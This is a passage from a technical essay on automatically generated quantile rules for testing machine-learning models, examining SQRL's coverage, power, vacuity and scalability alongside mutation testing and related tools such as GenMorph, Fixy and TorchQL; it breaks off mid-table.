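For a simple average one can estimate how much this matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of some measurement among patients, and suppose that no patient appears twice in the same batch. The variance of a batch's average around the average of the training set is

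σ² × (1/4,096 − 1/45,500)

for a batch from the training set, and

σ² × (1/4,096 + 1/45,500)

for a batch of new patients. The second variance is about 20% larger, which makes the standard deviation about 9% larger. If the averages follow a bell curve, bounds that contain exactly 98% of batches from the training set will contain about 96.6% of batches of new patients.

That loss is small, so reusing patients works much better for such a statistic than relying on 11 separate batches. But the estimate assumes a bell curve, which the ranking argument did not. The estimate also assumes that the new patients come from the same population as the old ones, and patients at another hospital may differ by far more.

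Boxes in street scenes are not independent samples either. Naik and colleagues learned their object rules from 855 KITTI images. Several images may show the same parked car as the camera approaches it, in which case 2,000 boxes contain less information than boxes around 2,000 different cars would.

### What the Jaccard check misses

SQRL compares training and validation bounds using the Jaccard index, which does not account for how many examples fall inside one interval but outside the other.

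Suppose the training bounds for a car's aspect ratio are 0.40 and 1.60, and the validation bounds are 0.40 and 1.70. The index is high (1.20/1.30, or 0.92), but if 10% of the validation cars have ratios between 1.60 and 1.70, the rule learned from the training set covers only 88% of the validation set.

A good rule can also score too low on the index to be accepted. If the training bounds are 0.07 and 2.77 and the validation bounds are 0.07 and 5.00, the index is only 0.55. But if just 0.5% of the validation cars have ratios between 2.77 and 5.00, the training rule still covers 97.5% of the validation cars.

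The result even depends on whether the ratio is height divided by width or width divided by height. In the earlier example, bounds of 0.40 to 1.60 and 0.50 to 1.70 gave an index of 0.85, enough to keep the rule at a tolerance of 0.2. If those bounds are for height divided by width, the equivalent bounds for width divided by height are 0.625 to 2.50 and 0.588 to 2.00. The index falls to 0.72, so the rule is discarded at the same tolerance, although it accepts and rejects the same boxes.

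Reusing patients also affects the check. The validation set for heart disease has about 10,500 patients, so each batch of 4,096 contains 39% of them, and the batches are very similar. By the variance formula above, with 10,500 in place of 45,500, the validation interval for an average would be about 18% narrower than the training interval even if both were perfectly centred. The index would be 0.82, and a tolerance of 0.1 would discard a completely stable pattern.

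A more direct check would keep the training bounds and count the validation examples that fall within them. Its precision depends on the number of examples. If all 22 validation batches for heart disease satisfied a rule, and the batches were independent, one could be 95% confident only that the rule's coverage was at least 87%. Showing coverage of at least 98% with the same confidence would take 149 batches with no violations.

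Object detection had no validation set, so the 98% applies only to the boxes used to set the bounds. Naik and colleagues tested EfficientPS on 200 other KITTI images, and they could have estimated coverage directly by counting how many of the human-drawn boxes in those images satisfied each rule.

### The direction of a rule

Unlike the car rule, SQRL's sentiment rules go from statistics to a label. The percentiles of neutral sentences alone therefore don't show how often such a rule is right, because that also depends on how many positive and negative sentences have the same scores.

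In the rule about fitness and news that FinBERT broke, the range for the fitness score is so narrow that it is probably one of the four buckets into which SQRL sorts sentences before it sets bounds on the second score. Imagine 1,000 sentences, of which 600 are neutral. A bucket would contain 150 of the neutral sentences, and 98% of these, or 147, would have a news score within the bounds. If these topics had no connection with sentiment, the counts would be:

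| | Both scores in range | At least one score out of range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 147 | 453 | 600 |
| Positive or negative | 98 | 302 | 400 |

Of the 245 sentences in range, 147 are neutral. That is 60%, the same as in the whole collection, so the rule would say nothing about sentiment. In general, let π be the share of all sentences that are neutral, *c* the share of neutral sentences in range and *s* the share of other sentences in range. Then

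P(neutral, given scores in range) = *c*π / [*c*π + *s*(1 − π)]

In this example, *c* is 0.245 and π is 0.6. For the rule to be right 98% of the time, *s* could be at most 0.0075, so no more than 3 of the 400 positive and negative sentences could fall in the range.

The direction of a rule also affects how strongly a violation suggests an error. A model that labelled all 1,000 sentences correctly would break the rule 98 times, once for each positive or negative sentence in range. The 2% exception rate does not limit these false alarms. With a rule in the other direction, such as the one about cars, correct outputs violate the rule about 2% of the time if the bounds hold for new data.

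Comparing intervals would not expose the problem, because the scores of neutral sentences could have the same bounds in the training and validation sets no matter how many positive sentences also scored within those bounds. Naik and colleagues may have used a different selection test for this task. Their results table lists the sentiment rules as logic rules on batches of 128 sentences, which suggests an F1 score, and that score takes both directions into account. However, their text describes rules about individual sentences. In their one printed example, the sentence about the Finnish web shop, the rule was right and FinBERT was wrong, but one example can't show how often the rule is right.

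### Spurious correlations above 98%

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in a dataset but has nothing to do with what makes a label correct. Naik and colleagues accept that SQRL may turn some of these into rules, but only those that hold in at least 98% of the data. Their example is that photographs often show dogs outdoors, but in fewer than 98% of cases, so SQRL would not learn that dogs must be outdoors.

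The reply works for that example, but some correlations pass the threshold easily. In MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, every digit is on a black background. Riccio and Tonella's study shows how such a correlation can affect an automated check. One of their checkers, SelfOracle, compresses and reconstructs each image with a neural network and rejects images with a large reconstruction error. They set its threshold to reject only 0.01% of ordinary training images, so it works much like a one-sided quantile rule with that exception rate, although it fits a curve to the errors instead of taking a percentile directly.

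Another program, DeepXplore, altered the digits and often left backgrounds that were no longer completely black. Pairs of human judges agreed that 75 of the altered images showed recognisable digits and that 18 were not digits. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 and accepted all 18. Riccio and Tonella attribute the rejections to properties, such as these backgrounds, that never occur in the original dataset. A threshold of 98%, or even 99.99%, would not exclude a pattern that holds for every training example.

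Street scenes can contain similar patterns. One of SQRL's six statistics for boxes is the vertical position of the bottom edge. If every recording vehicle carries its camera at the same height, the bounds on this position partly reflect that height. A validation set recorded by the same vehicles would give nearly identical bounds, so the Jaccard index would be high.

Dividing data into groups also makes the threshold easier to pass. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 dogs are outdoors, which is too few for a general rule. If a program sorts the photographs into four groups by the size of the dog, one group might have 248 of its 250 dogs outdoors, or 99.2%. In a very small group, a rule can pass the threshold by luck. If 90% of dogs are outdoors, 20 dogs picked at random have a 12% chance of all being outdoors.

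For logic rules, the reply fails for a different reason, which is that the 98% is a share of batches. Suppose that in a typical batch of 256 photographs, 100 are outdoors and 20 show dogs. If 14 of those 20 are outdoors, the link between dogs and the outdoors holds for only 70% of the dogs. The link's F1 score is 28/120, or 0.23, and SQRL can set bounds around 0.23 that contain the scores of 98% of the batches. The resulting rule requires a model's predictions to reproduce the correlation at its usual strength.

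A spurious rule of this kind can have high coverage and still favour the worse model. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 dogs in a dataset are outdoors, and a rule requires every animal labelled "dog" to be outdoors. A model that recognises dogs by the grass around them misses the ten indoor dogs but never breaks the rule, while a model that finds all 1,000 dogs breaks it ten times.

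## Expressivity, or being able to reveal a fault

High coverage limits false alarms, but a rule with high coverage may never catch a mistake. Expressivity is supposed to prevent this. Naik and colleagues define it as the capacity to capture complex patterns, but they also describe their finished rules as "expressive enough to find faults in models", and a rule can have either property without the other.

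The rule that the area of every "car" box equals its width times its height relates three statistics, but it can't reveal a fault because every possible box satisfies it, including the street-wide "car". The 35 rules that SQRL generated for intensive-care records are much simpler, each giving a range for one measurement. SAITS, the model that fills gaps in the records, broke them about 197 times per patient. A record has 35 × 48 = 1,680 values, so even if SQRL checked all of them, nearly 12% were out of range. Correct values would break the rules about 2% of the time if the missing values resembled the recorded ones.

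A rule's ability to find faults is the share of wrong outputs that break it, which statisticians would call its power:

power = P(φ(X) < *a* or φ(X) > *b*, given that X is wrong)

Coverage concerns only correct outputs, so a rule can have 98% coverage and any power from 0 to 100%.

### Vacuous rules

The rule about area is vacuous, like the rule that a "car" box must be at least one pixel wide. Engineers who verify computer chips know this problem. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a requirement that an acknowledgement must follow every request. A design that never receives a request passes without any test of its acknowledgements. They cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. The researchers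 also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

The usual check is to replace part of the requirement and see whether the result changes. For example, a tester can replace "an acknowledgement follows" with "false" in the requirement "if a request occurs, an acknowledgement follows". The new requirement holds only if no request ever occurs, so a design that still passes has satisfied the original vacuously. Similarly, for a rule about the shape of riders, if a detector's outputs satisfy "if the label is rider, then false", the detector detected no riders and the original rule tested nothing.

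The rider rule might still reveal a fault in another set of images, but no box can break the area rule. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls a specification like the area rule inherently vacuous, meaning that it is vacuous whatever the system does.

Most quantile rules pass both checks, because about 2% of the training data breaks them by design. They can still be useless if wrong outputs break them no more often than correct ones. Suppose a detector draws 10,000 "car" boxes, 500 of them around sheds, and a rule bounds the horizontal position of each box's centre. If sheds and cars appear at similar horizontal positions, about 190 correct boxes and 10 wrong ones break the rule. Only 5% of the violations are faults, the same share as in all the boxes, so a tester would do as well by picking boxes at random. To detect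 this problem, the tester needs some outputs known to be wrong.

### What three rules about cars can catch

The car rules show how the choice of statistic affects power. The table applies three of them to wrong "car" boxes. The bounds on width alone, 8 and 1,500 pixels, are invented for the example. The other bounds are SQRL's, with the aspect ratio read as height divided by width. The rule in the last column sorts cars into four groups by aspect ratio and bounds the width in each group.

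| Wrong "car" box | Width × height in pixels | Width alone | Aspect ratio alone | Width given aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low box across the street | 2,000 × 130 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Taller box across the street | 2,000 × 400 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Front of a house | 500 × 800 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Strip of kerb | 300 × 15 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Distant speck | 5 × 10 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
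| Garden shed | 120 × 100 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Only the pair rule catches the house front, whose width and shape are each acceptable for a car, but which is too wide for that shape. The pair rule misses the strip of kerb because its flattest group includes every ratio below 0.81, however small. SQRL therefore keeps the simpler rules as well, and flags any box that breaks at least one rule. More complex rules also need more data and can raise more false alarms.

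None of SQRL's other rules about objects could reliably catch the shed either. If two outputs have the same value of φ, every bound on φ accepts both or rejects both. SQRL's six statistics for boxes follow from four numbers: the width, the height, the horizontal centre and the bottom edge. These numbers fix the position of the box but contain no information about the pixels inside it. A "car" box around a shed therefore passes or fails the same rules as an identical "car" box around a car, however many rules SQRL generates from these statistics. Catching the shed would require a statistic of the image itself, and Naik and colleagues suggest lighting, textures or the predictions of another model.

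### When the output is missing

When the detector overlooks a pedestrian, it draws no box, so a rule about boxes can't be applied to that pedestrian. A detector that drew no boxes at all would satisfy all 252 of SQRL's object rules, just as the chip that received no requests satisfied its requirement. A developer could reduce the number of violations by making the detector discard more of its uncertain boxes, even though some of them are around real people.

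Missed objects are a serious problem for self-driving cars. *Failing to Learn* (2017) observed that test drivers notice phantom objects more easily than missed ones, because the vehicle often stops or swerves for a phantom object. Detectors at the time also missed far more objects than they falsely detected.

Ordinary programs have the same problem. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a function that should return every element of one list that does not appear in another. Its specification requires every returned element to be in the first list and not in the second, but does not require the function to return all such elements, so an empty list always passes.

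A rule can reveal an omission only if it uses a statistic that changes when an output is missing, such as the number of pedestrians in an image. A single image is rarely enough. If street scenes contain anywhere from 0 to 12 pedestrians, a model that detects four out of five still satisfies a rule based on that range.

A batch gives more information than a single image. Suppose that images contain two pedestrians on average, with a standard deviation of three, and that a detector misses one pedestrian in ten at random. Its average count is then 1.8. Suppose also that a rule accepts the range that would contain 98% of batch averages if every count were correct. With 256 images per batch, that range is about 1.56 to 2.44, and only about 8% of the detector's batches fall outside it. With 4,096 images, the range narrows to about 1.89 to 2.11, and about 98% of batches fall outside it. These figures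 assume that batch averages follow a bell curve. The rule can't identify which images have missing pedestrians, and it fails to reveal the fault if the detector also reports as many nonexistent pedestrians as it misses.

A rule that compares video frames, such as one written in the query language TorchQL, can expose a pedestrian whom the detector briefly loses, but not one it never finds. A separate monitor can look for signs of a missed object in a single frame. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) trains one on the internal features of a traffic-sign detector to judge whether it has missed a sign. *LFA* (2026) trains its monitor on whole frames and labels a frame as an error if any real object has no predicted box of the same class with an overlap of at least 0.5. Those labels require the true boxes, so, unlike SQRL's percentiles, the monitor depends on human annotation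 of missed objects.

### Statistics computed by another model

Many properties of text, such as politeness, cannot be calculated with a formula. To write a rule about how many of a chatbot's answers are polite, a tester might use a second language model to judge the answers, but that model's mistakes then affect the statistic.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity *q*₁, the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀, the share of bad answers it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge accepts on average

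*q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

In one of the paper's examples, *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, so the judge would accept 84% of answers when 90% are good and 78% when 80% are good.

A quantile rule partly corrects for this, because the same judge scores the training data that the program takes the bounds from. If 90% of the training answers are polite, the rule compares the model with the 84% that the judge scores as polite. But a difference of 10 percentage points still appears as only 6 in the judge's scores, so by the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need more than three times as many answers to detect it.

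The correction fails if the judge makes different errors on the model's answers than on the training data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with a single set of error rates can introduce bias when the judge errs differently on each. Answer length is one possible cause of such differences. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how far innocuous padding influenced eight judges, and found a bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. If a chatbot writes longer answers than the people who wrote the training data, a judge with this bias could cause violations even when the answers are just as good.

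Stronger judges are still inconsistent. In the same experiments, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. Adding judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. The figure falls to 81.6% under the paper's statistical model of dependence, with an assumed correlation of 0.5.

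Language models are also poor at noticing what is missing, so using one as the statistic may not solve the problem of the undetected pedestrian. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models performed poorly when asked to identify text removed from a document. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped substantially, but this requires already knowing where the gaps are. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers with two missing and found the missing answers only 10–15% of the time.

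*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for clinical notes. A verification panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The paper's explanation is that a judge can point to a wrong dose in the text, while an omission leaves nothing to cite. An automated search for better judge instructions produced a prompt that replaces the search for omissions with checks for specific items. This works if someone can say in advance what a note should contain, but it does not carry over to finding missed pedestrians in a street scene, because nobody can list the pedestrians without first finding them.

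### Mutation testing

Measuring a test's power to reveal faults requires wrong outputs, and software testers often create them deliberately. In mutation testing, a program creates altered versions of the code under test, called mutants, by making small changes such as deleting a line or replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Fontes and Gay found that 55% of the 22 studies in their review of machine-learned oracles used this score.

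A surviving mutant may reveal a weak rule, but no test can kill a mutant that behaves the same as the original program. *MutDafny* created 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, and the programs' specifications killed 82% of them on average. Sorting the survivors into weak specifications and harmless changes took manual work. The weaknesses it exposed included the specification that accepted an empty list.

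### GenMorph

SQRL sets its bounds from correct examples alone, so nothing in the procedure rewards a rule for catching wrong outputs. GenMorph, which Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *GENMORPH*, built for programs in the language Java, uses mutants to search for rules that do. Its rules are metamorphic relations, which state how a program's outputs should relate when its input changes in a known way. Each relation has the form

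*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If the two inputs are related by *R*ᵢ, the two outputs should be related by *R*ₒ. Ayerdi and colleagues define the two kinds of error as follows:

- A false positive is a pair of inputs for which the program gives correct outputs and *R*ᵢ holds, but *R*ₒ does not. It is a false alarm.
- A false negative is a pair of inputs and a mutant, where the mutant changes at least one of the two outputs but the relation as a whole still holds. It is a missed fault.

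GenMorph looks for relations with no false positives and as few false negatives as possible. It is stricter about false positives because a person has to inspect each one, whereas one relation can catch faults that another misses.

It first runs the original program and its mutants on many inputs and records the results. It then chooses an input change from a set of templates, such as adding a constant to a number or reversing a list. To find a matching output relation, it uses genetic programming, which combines and randomly alters formulas over many generations and keeps the best.

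The search maintains two populations of 1,000 relations each. One ranks relations by false positives and breaks ties by false negatives, while the other reverses the order. If relations still tie, the shorter one ranks higher. A vacuous relation has no false positives, so ranking on false positives alone would tie it with the best relations. The false-negative tie-break ranks it lower. Every ten generations, the populations exchange their best members.

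One of the test programs computes powers, with pow(*k*, *e*) returning *k* to the power *e*. Slightly simplified, one relation that GenMorph found is

pow(*k*, *e* − 1) = pow(*k*, *e*) / *k*

For *k* = −128 and *e* = 2, the program correctly returns 16,384, and for *e* = 1 it returns −128. Dividing 16,384 by −128 gives −128, so the relation holds. One mutant, which lacks the line that repeatedly squares *k*, returns −128 in both cases. Since −128/−128 is 1, not −128, the relation fails, which kills the mutant.

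The same two runs also fit the invalid relation pow(*k*, *e* − 1) ≠ pow(*k*, *e*). This relation raises a false alarm when *k* is 1, because every power of 1 is 1. It also misses the fault when the mutant wrongly returns 2 for 2⁸ and 8 for 2⁷, because the two outputs differ. The valid relation rejects these outputs because 2/2 is not 8. However, it would miss the fault in a program that returned 0 for every input, since 0 = 0/*k* whenever *k* is not 0.

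Relations that fit the recorded runs may fail on others, so GenMorph filters them with new inputs, using the test generator Randoop and then OASIs, a tool that searches specifically for false alarms. The filters rejected more than half of the relations for 13 of the 23 Java methods evaluated. For 17 of the 23, OASIs found false alarms that Randoop had missed.

Ayerdi and colleagues call a mutation score above 20% effective. GenMorph's average score, counting rejected relations as zero, exceeded 20% for 18 of the 23 methods and 50% for 10. The evaluation created its test inputs and mutants with different tools from the search, so GenMorph couldn't score well merely by fitting the mutants used in the search.

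AutoMR, an earlier generator, considers only false positives when it searches. Ayerdi and colleagues compared it with GenMorph on 10 numerical methods, and GenMorph had the higher mutation score on nine. On the tenth, the hyperbolic sine, GenMorph scored 21% and AutoMR scored 23%. AutoMR was left with no relations for five of the methods because its clean-up step had removed them as redundant. The two systems also ran under different search limits, so the result can't be attributed entirely to GenMorph's use of false negatives.

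Randoop and a similar tool, EvoSuite, generate tests that record the program's answer to a particular input and report any later change. These tests usually killed more mutants than GenMorph's relations did, but adding the relations killed further mutants for 7 of the 23 methods with Randoop and 14 with EvoSuite. For a method that finds the next prime number, the relations raised Randoop's score from 80% to 95%.

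GenMorph takes the original program's behaviour as correct. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a later change has broken something, but any bug already in the program can end up in the relations. Ayerdi and colleagues accept that a person might need to check that the relations describe the intended behaviour.

### Seeding faults in a learned model

A detector or classifier makes mistakes before anyone alters it, so its original outputs can't serve as the standard. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) counts a mutant as killed by an input only if the original model classifies the input correctly and the mutant does not. The tester therefore needs the correct label for each input, which brings back the oracle problem.

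Training is also partly random, so two models trained on the same data may disagree on an input even if neither is a mutant. Ahmed and colleagues trained each model five times. For each input, they recorded a killing probability, which is the share of the five model pairs in which the input killed the mutant.

The repeated training takes a lot of time. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) reports that creating and analysing such mutants for one small model that reads handwritten digits took more than 123 hours. Its method of selecting mutants that are realistic and hard to kill reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6%. Altering the weights of a trained model takes far less computation because it avoids retraining, but Ahmed and colleagues found that it imitates real bugs less well.

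They compared mutants with 86 real bugs in training code or data, using two measures. Coupling is the share of a mutant's total killing probability that the real bug matches on the same inputs. Overlap also falls when inputs expose only the real bug. Suppose four inputs kill a mutant with probabilities 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and expose a real bug with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The smaller values in each pair total 0.6 and the larger values total 2.8. Coupling is 0.6 divided by the mutant's total of 1.0, or 0.6, and overlap is 0.6 divided by 2.8, or about 0.21.

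These invented figures are close to the best medians in the study. Among changes made before training, the most realistic reached a median coupling of about 0.6, and median overlaps ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. So inputs that kill a mutant are fairly likely to expose the real bug too, but they account for only a small part of the wrong predictions the bug causes. A rule could therefore reveal most of the mutants and still miss most of these wrong predictions.

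Altering the outputs instead of the model takes less work. *Spec-Harness* (2026) does this for ordinary programs, creating up to five wrong outputs from each correct one and counting how many a specification rejects. A vacuous specification, which accepts every output, scores 1.0 for avoiding false alarms and 0.0 for rejecting wrong outputs.

The same method would work for the rule that a car's aspect ratio lies between 0.07 and 2.77, starting from hand-drawn boxes. The table shows estimated results, assuming that the logarithms of the true ratios follow a bell curve with 1% of cars beyond each bound.

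| Change to a correct "car" box | Share of altered boxes that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Moved sideways | 2% |
| Made twice as wide | 7% |
| Made five times as wide | 39% |
| Made ten times as wide | 72% |
| Deleted | 0% |

The measured power depends heavily on which faults the tester seeds. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found the same with specifications written by language models, where a specification counts as complete only if it kills every mutant. Claude-4.5 scored 0.21 with all the mutants and 0.29 without those created by a language model. For a detector, the mixture of stretched, shifted and deleted boxes should match the mistakes the detector makes in use. Estimating that mixture requires people to check a sample of its outputs.

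## Scalability, or producing rules without reviewing each one

A program has to generate the rules, somebody may have to review them, and somebody has to examine the outputs that break them. The scalability requirement is only that nobody has to review each rule. A system can meet it and still need an impractical amount of computing, or produce more violations than anyone could read.

### The cost of generating rules

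With *m* labels, *n* statistics and up to *k* statistics per rule, the number of rules is on the order of *m* × *n*^*k*. The table gives the number of rules for SQRL's seven classes of street object, with the six statistics it used and with twelve.

| Most statistics in one rule (*k*) | 6 statistics | 12 statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 84 |
| 2 | 252 | 1,008 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 12,096 |

For *k* = 2 and six statistics, the formula gives the exact number of rules SQRL generated. For *k* = 3, it is somewhat too high. If no statistic may appear twice in a rule, the total is 7 × (6 + 30 + 120) = 1,092.

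Computers can handle this many rules. If setting the bounds took a tenth of a second per rule, one processor would need about eight hours for the 292,129 heart-disease rules.

A shortage of data would become a problem sooner. To bound one statistic within groups formed by two others, SQRL would have to sort the boxes into 4 × 4 = 16 groups. With 2,000 car boxes, each group would have 125 on average, but a rarer class with 120 boxes would have only seven or eight per group, too few to estimate percentiles reliably.

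### The argument against review

The table shows how long a person would take to review the rules for SQRL's five tasks, assuming 30 seconds to read each rule and decide whether to keep it.

| Task | Reviewing every generated rule | Reviewing only the rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 2,434 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Photographs | 609 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Street scenes | 2.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
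| Intensive care | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Financial sentiment | 66 hours | 1.3 hours |

Reviewing all the heart-disease rules would take one person more than a year of full-time work. But SQRL discarded most of its rules automatically, and a person could have read the 1,185 that remained across all five tasks in about ten hours. Even at five minutes per rule, the work would have taken about 100 hours. So the time needed for review is a weak reason to skip it once a program has narrowed the collection.

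Naik and colleagues also have a reason that does not depend on cost, which is that review would achieve nothing. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People review a generated rule to check that it is correct.
2. A quantile rule is correct if it holds for a share 1 − δ of the data.
3. Every quantile rule holds for that share by construction, because the program places the bounds at the matching percentiles.
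4. So nobody needs to review a quantile rule.

The third premise is true of the training data, although bounds based on few examples may hold for a smaller share of new data. The first premise is more doubtful, because a reviewer can also judge whether a rule is relevant and whether it means what its author intended.

Naik and colleagues write that no human needs to check whether a quantile rule is "good or bad". But they define a good rule as one with tight bounds and a bad rule as one with very loose bounds, and they accept that loose rules may be vacuous. Both kinds hold for the chosen share of the data, so a rule can be correct by construction and still be bad.

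A reviewer who read their rule about people, with its bounds of 0.35 and 0.57, alongside DebugML's definition of the aspect ratio would suspect that the ratio was inverted. The percentile calculation cannot reveal the problem, because the rule holds for 98% of the training data whichever way the ratio is calculated. If the program then calculated the ratio the other way for the model's outputs, almost every correct box around a standing pedestrian would break the rule.

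A defender of SQRL could reply that people judge relevance when they choose the statistics, so they need not judge it again for every rule. Besides, few reviewers could say whether the F1 score of a statement about smoking and heart disease should lie between 0.14 and 0.18. A tester can instead measure whether a rule helps find errors. Naik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an output is wrong from the rules it breaks. The classifier's weights indicate which rules are associated with errors. This requires some labelled outputs, but the same labels can be used for every rule.

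This reply works well for numerical bounds, which people are bad at judging. It works less well for combinations of statistics, because a pair can have a meaning that neither statistic has alone. For example, a rule that bounds the width of cars by their horizontal position may partly reflect which side of the road traffic drives on. A reviewer who noticed this could remove the rule before anyone tested the model in a country that drives on the other side. The classifier would detect the problem only if its labelled outputs included scenes from such a country.

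As a compromise, the scalability requirement allows a person to review a random sample of the rules. If a reviewer read 100 of the heart-disease rules and judged 10 of them irrelevant, the share of irrelevant rules in the whole collection would probably be between 5% and 18%. At 30 seconds per rule, this review takes less than an hour, and the reviewer can change the schema if the share is too high.

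### What people supplied to SQRL

Nobody reviewed individual rules, but people made many of the decisions that shaped them. They chose the schema, the statistics, the number of groups, the batch sizes and the 98% threshold. For financial news, they also picked the two language models that score each sentence for seven emotions and 19 topics. SQRL also depended on human annotation for the labelled boxes around street objects and the 16 characteristics marked on each ImageNet-X photograph.

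Annotating ImageNet-X took a lot of work. Its 12,000 training images have 192,000 yes-or-no marks in total, more than two for each of the 73,032 rules that SQRL generated. But the marks already existed, and generating more rules from them takes no further annotation.

Most of these decisions affect many rules at once, which saves effort but also spreads mistakes. For each of the seven classes, each of the six box statistics appears in one rule on its own and in 10 rules about pairs. If the program inverted the aspect ratio, the mistake would affect 77 of the 252 rules.

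### Systems that leave more to people

With model assertions, people write each rule themselves. Kang and colleagues wrote six, none longer than 60 lines of code including helper functions. They measured precision, the share of violations that are real errors, by checking 50 randomly chosen violations of each assertion by hand. Precision ranged from 88% to 100%. The data made high precision easier to reach in at least one case, because the researchers who supplied the 50 hours of television news footage already knew it was problematic.

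Their software can also generate some assertions from a short description. For television news, the developer writes one function that returns a person's identity and another that returns attributes that should stay the same, such as gender and hair colour. The software generates a check for each attribute. If the developer sets a time limit, it also checks that people do not appear and disappear too quickly.

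Some of the same researchers later used model assertions at an autonomous-vehicle developer and found them hard to write for complex systems. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduced Fixy, a system that requires less from the user. The user writes a few lines of code to calculate a feature, such as a box's volume or an object's speed. Fixy learns from existing labels how common each value is, so it treats a speed of 30 mph as likely and 300 mph as unlikely.

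Fixy ranks possible errors instead of applying fixed bounds. It puts the least likely objects at the top when searching for phantom objects, and the most likely ones at the top when searching for objects that human labellers missed. If a model has detected a truck consistently over several frames, with a plausible size and speed, but no human has labelled it, a label is probably missing. On two driving datasets, Fixy found up to 75% of the errors, and its precision in finding label errors was twice that of handwritten assertions.

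The ranking matters because the company could not have its expert auditors check every label. With a ranked list, auditors can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. SQRL's violations are unranked, so a tester with time to read only 100 of them has no guide for choosing which ones.

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program that proposes rules for people to accept or reject. Each rule replaces some words in a sentence without changing its meaning, so a model's answer should stay the same. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures should give the same answer when "colour" replaces "color", but this change turned 2.2% of one model's correct answers into wrong ones.

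The program first paraphrases individual sentences using translation models and looks for paraphrases that change the model's answer. It then generalises these into replacement rules. A rule qualifies only if at least 90% of the sentences it produces keep their original meaning. The program uses an automatic scorer to check whether the meaning has changed.

Experts nevertheless rejected many of the rules, accepting on average 8.69 of 20 for questions about pictures and 17.32 of 20 for film reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the bad rules to mistakes by the scorer. This result does not apply directly to SQRL's car rule, because counting boxes within bounds requires no judgement of meaning. It is more relevant to rules whose statistics come from another model, such as those for financial sentiment.

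A separate experiment compared people's paraphrases with the program's. Each paraphrase was meant to change the model's answer to a question about a picture without changing the question's meaning. Crowd workers who wrote their own paraphrases succeeded in 34% of comparisons, and the program's top choice succeeded in 36%. When workers picked the best of the program's top five, the success rate rose to 45%. Workers choosing from a short list could use their knowledge of language without having to guess the model's weaknesses.

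In other systems, people write the rules and a program generates the inputs. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues present NOMOS, a language for rules that compare several runs of a model. For example, a bank's model that denies someone a loan should still deny it if that person's income falls. NOMOS turns such a rule into a test program, which creates inputs and checks the results until it reaches a limit the user sets. In their case studies, the test programs were 5.2 to 6.3 times as long as the rules.

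*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) applies this approach to images. Its example rule is that a self-driving car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane. The rule comes from a Virginia law against following too closely, but it covers only clear cases and does not require the car to brake, so a model that breaks the rule also breaks the law.

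To test the rule, RBT4DNN finds training images that show a vehicle in this position and fine-tunes an image generator on them. The generator then produces similar new scenes, and a program checks whether the tested model accelerates. Mozumder and colleagues evaluated the method on 23 requirements across four datasets. People can easily review 23 rules, and each can be justified by something outside the data, such as a traffic law. The method scales by generating many images for each rule, but some of those images may be wrong. If the generator draws the other vehicle 20 metres away, the model may be right to accelerate, and the violation is then a false alarm.

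### Narrowing a rule with TorchQL

*TorchQL* (Naik, Stein and colleagues, 2024), from the same researchers as SQRL, also returns to rules that people write. It presents a query language for searching a model's predictions, with scalability, interactivity and expressivity as the criteria. Scalability here means that a computer can check rules on large datasets, and no longer concerns human supervision. Interactivity means that users can test a rule, inspect its violations and revise it. Validity is not one of the criteria, but users work towards it when they revise a rule to remove false alarms.

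The main example is a pedestrian whom a detector, OneFormer, finds in two video frames and misses in the next. The data are 15,000 frames from Cityscapes. The user does not know the right rule at the start and reaches it in three steps. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10 seconds for a person to examine each frame.

| What the query looks for | Frames found | Share of all frames | Time to examine them |
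|---|---|---|---|
| At least one predicted pedestrian | 4,591 | 31% | 12.8 hours |
| A different number of pedestrians in the next frame | 3,638 | 24% | 10.1 hours |
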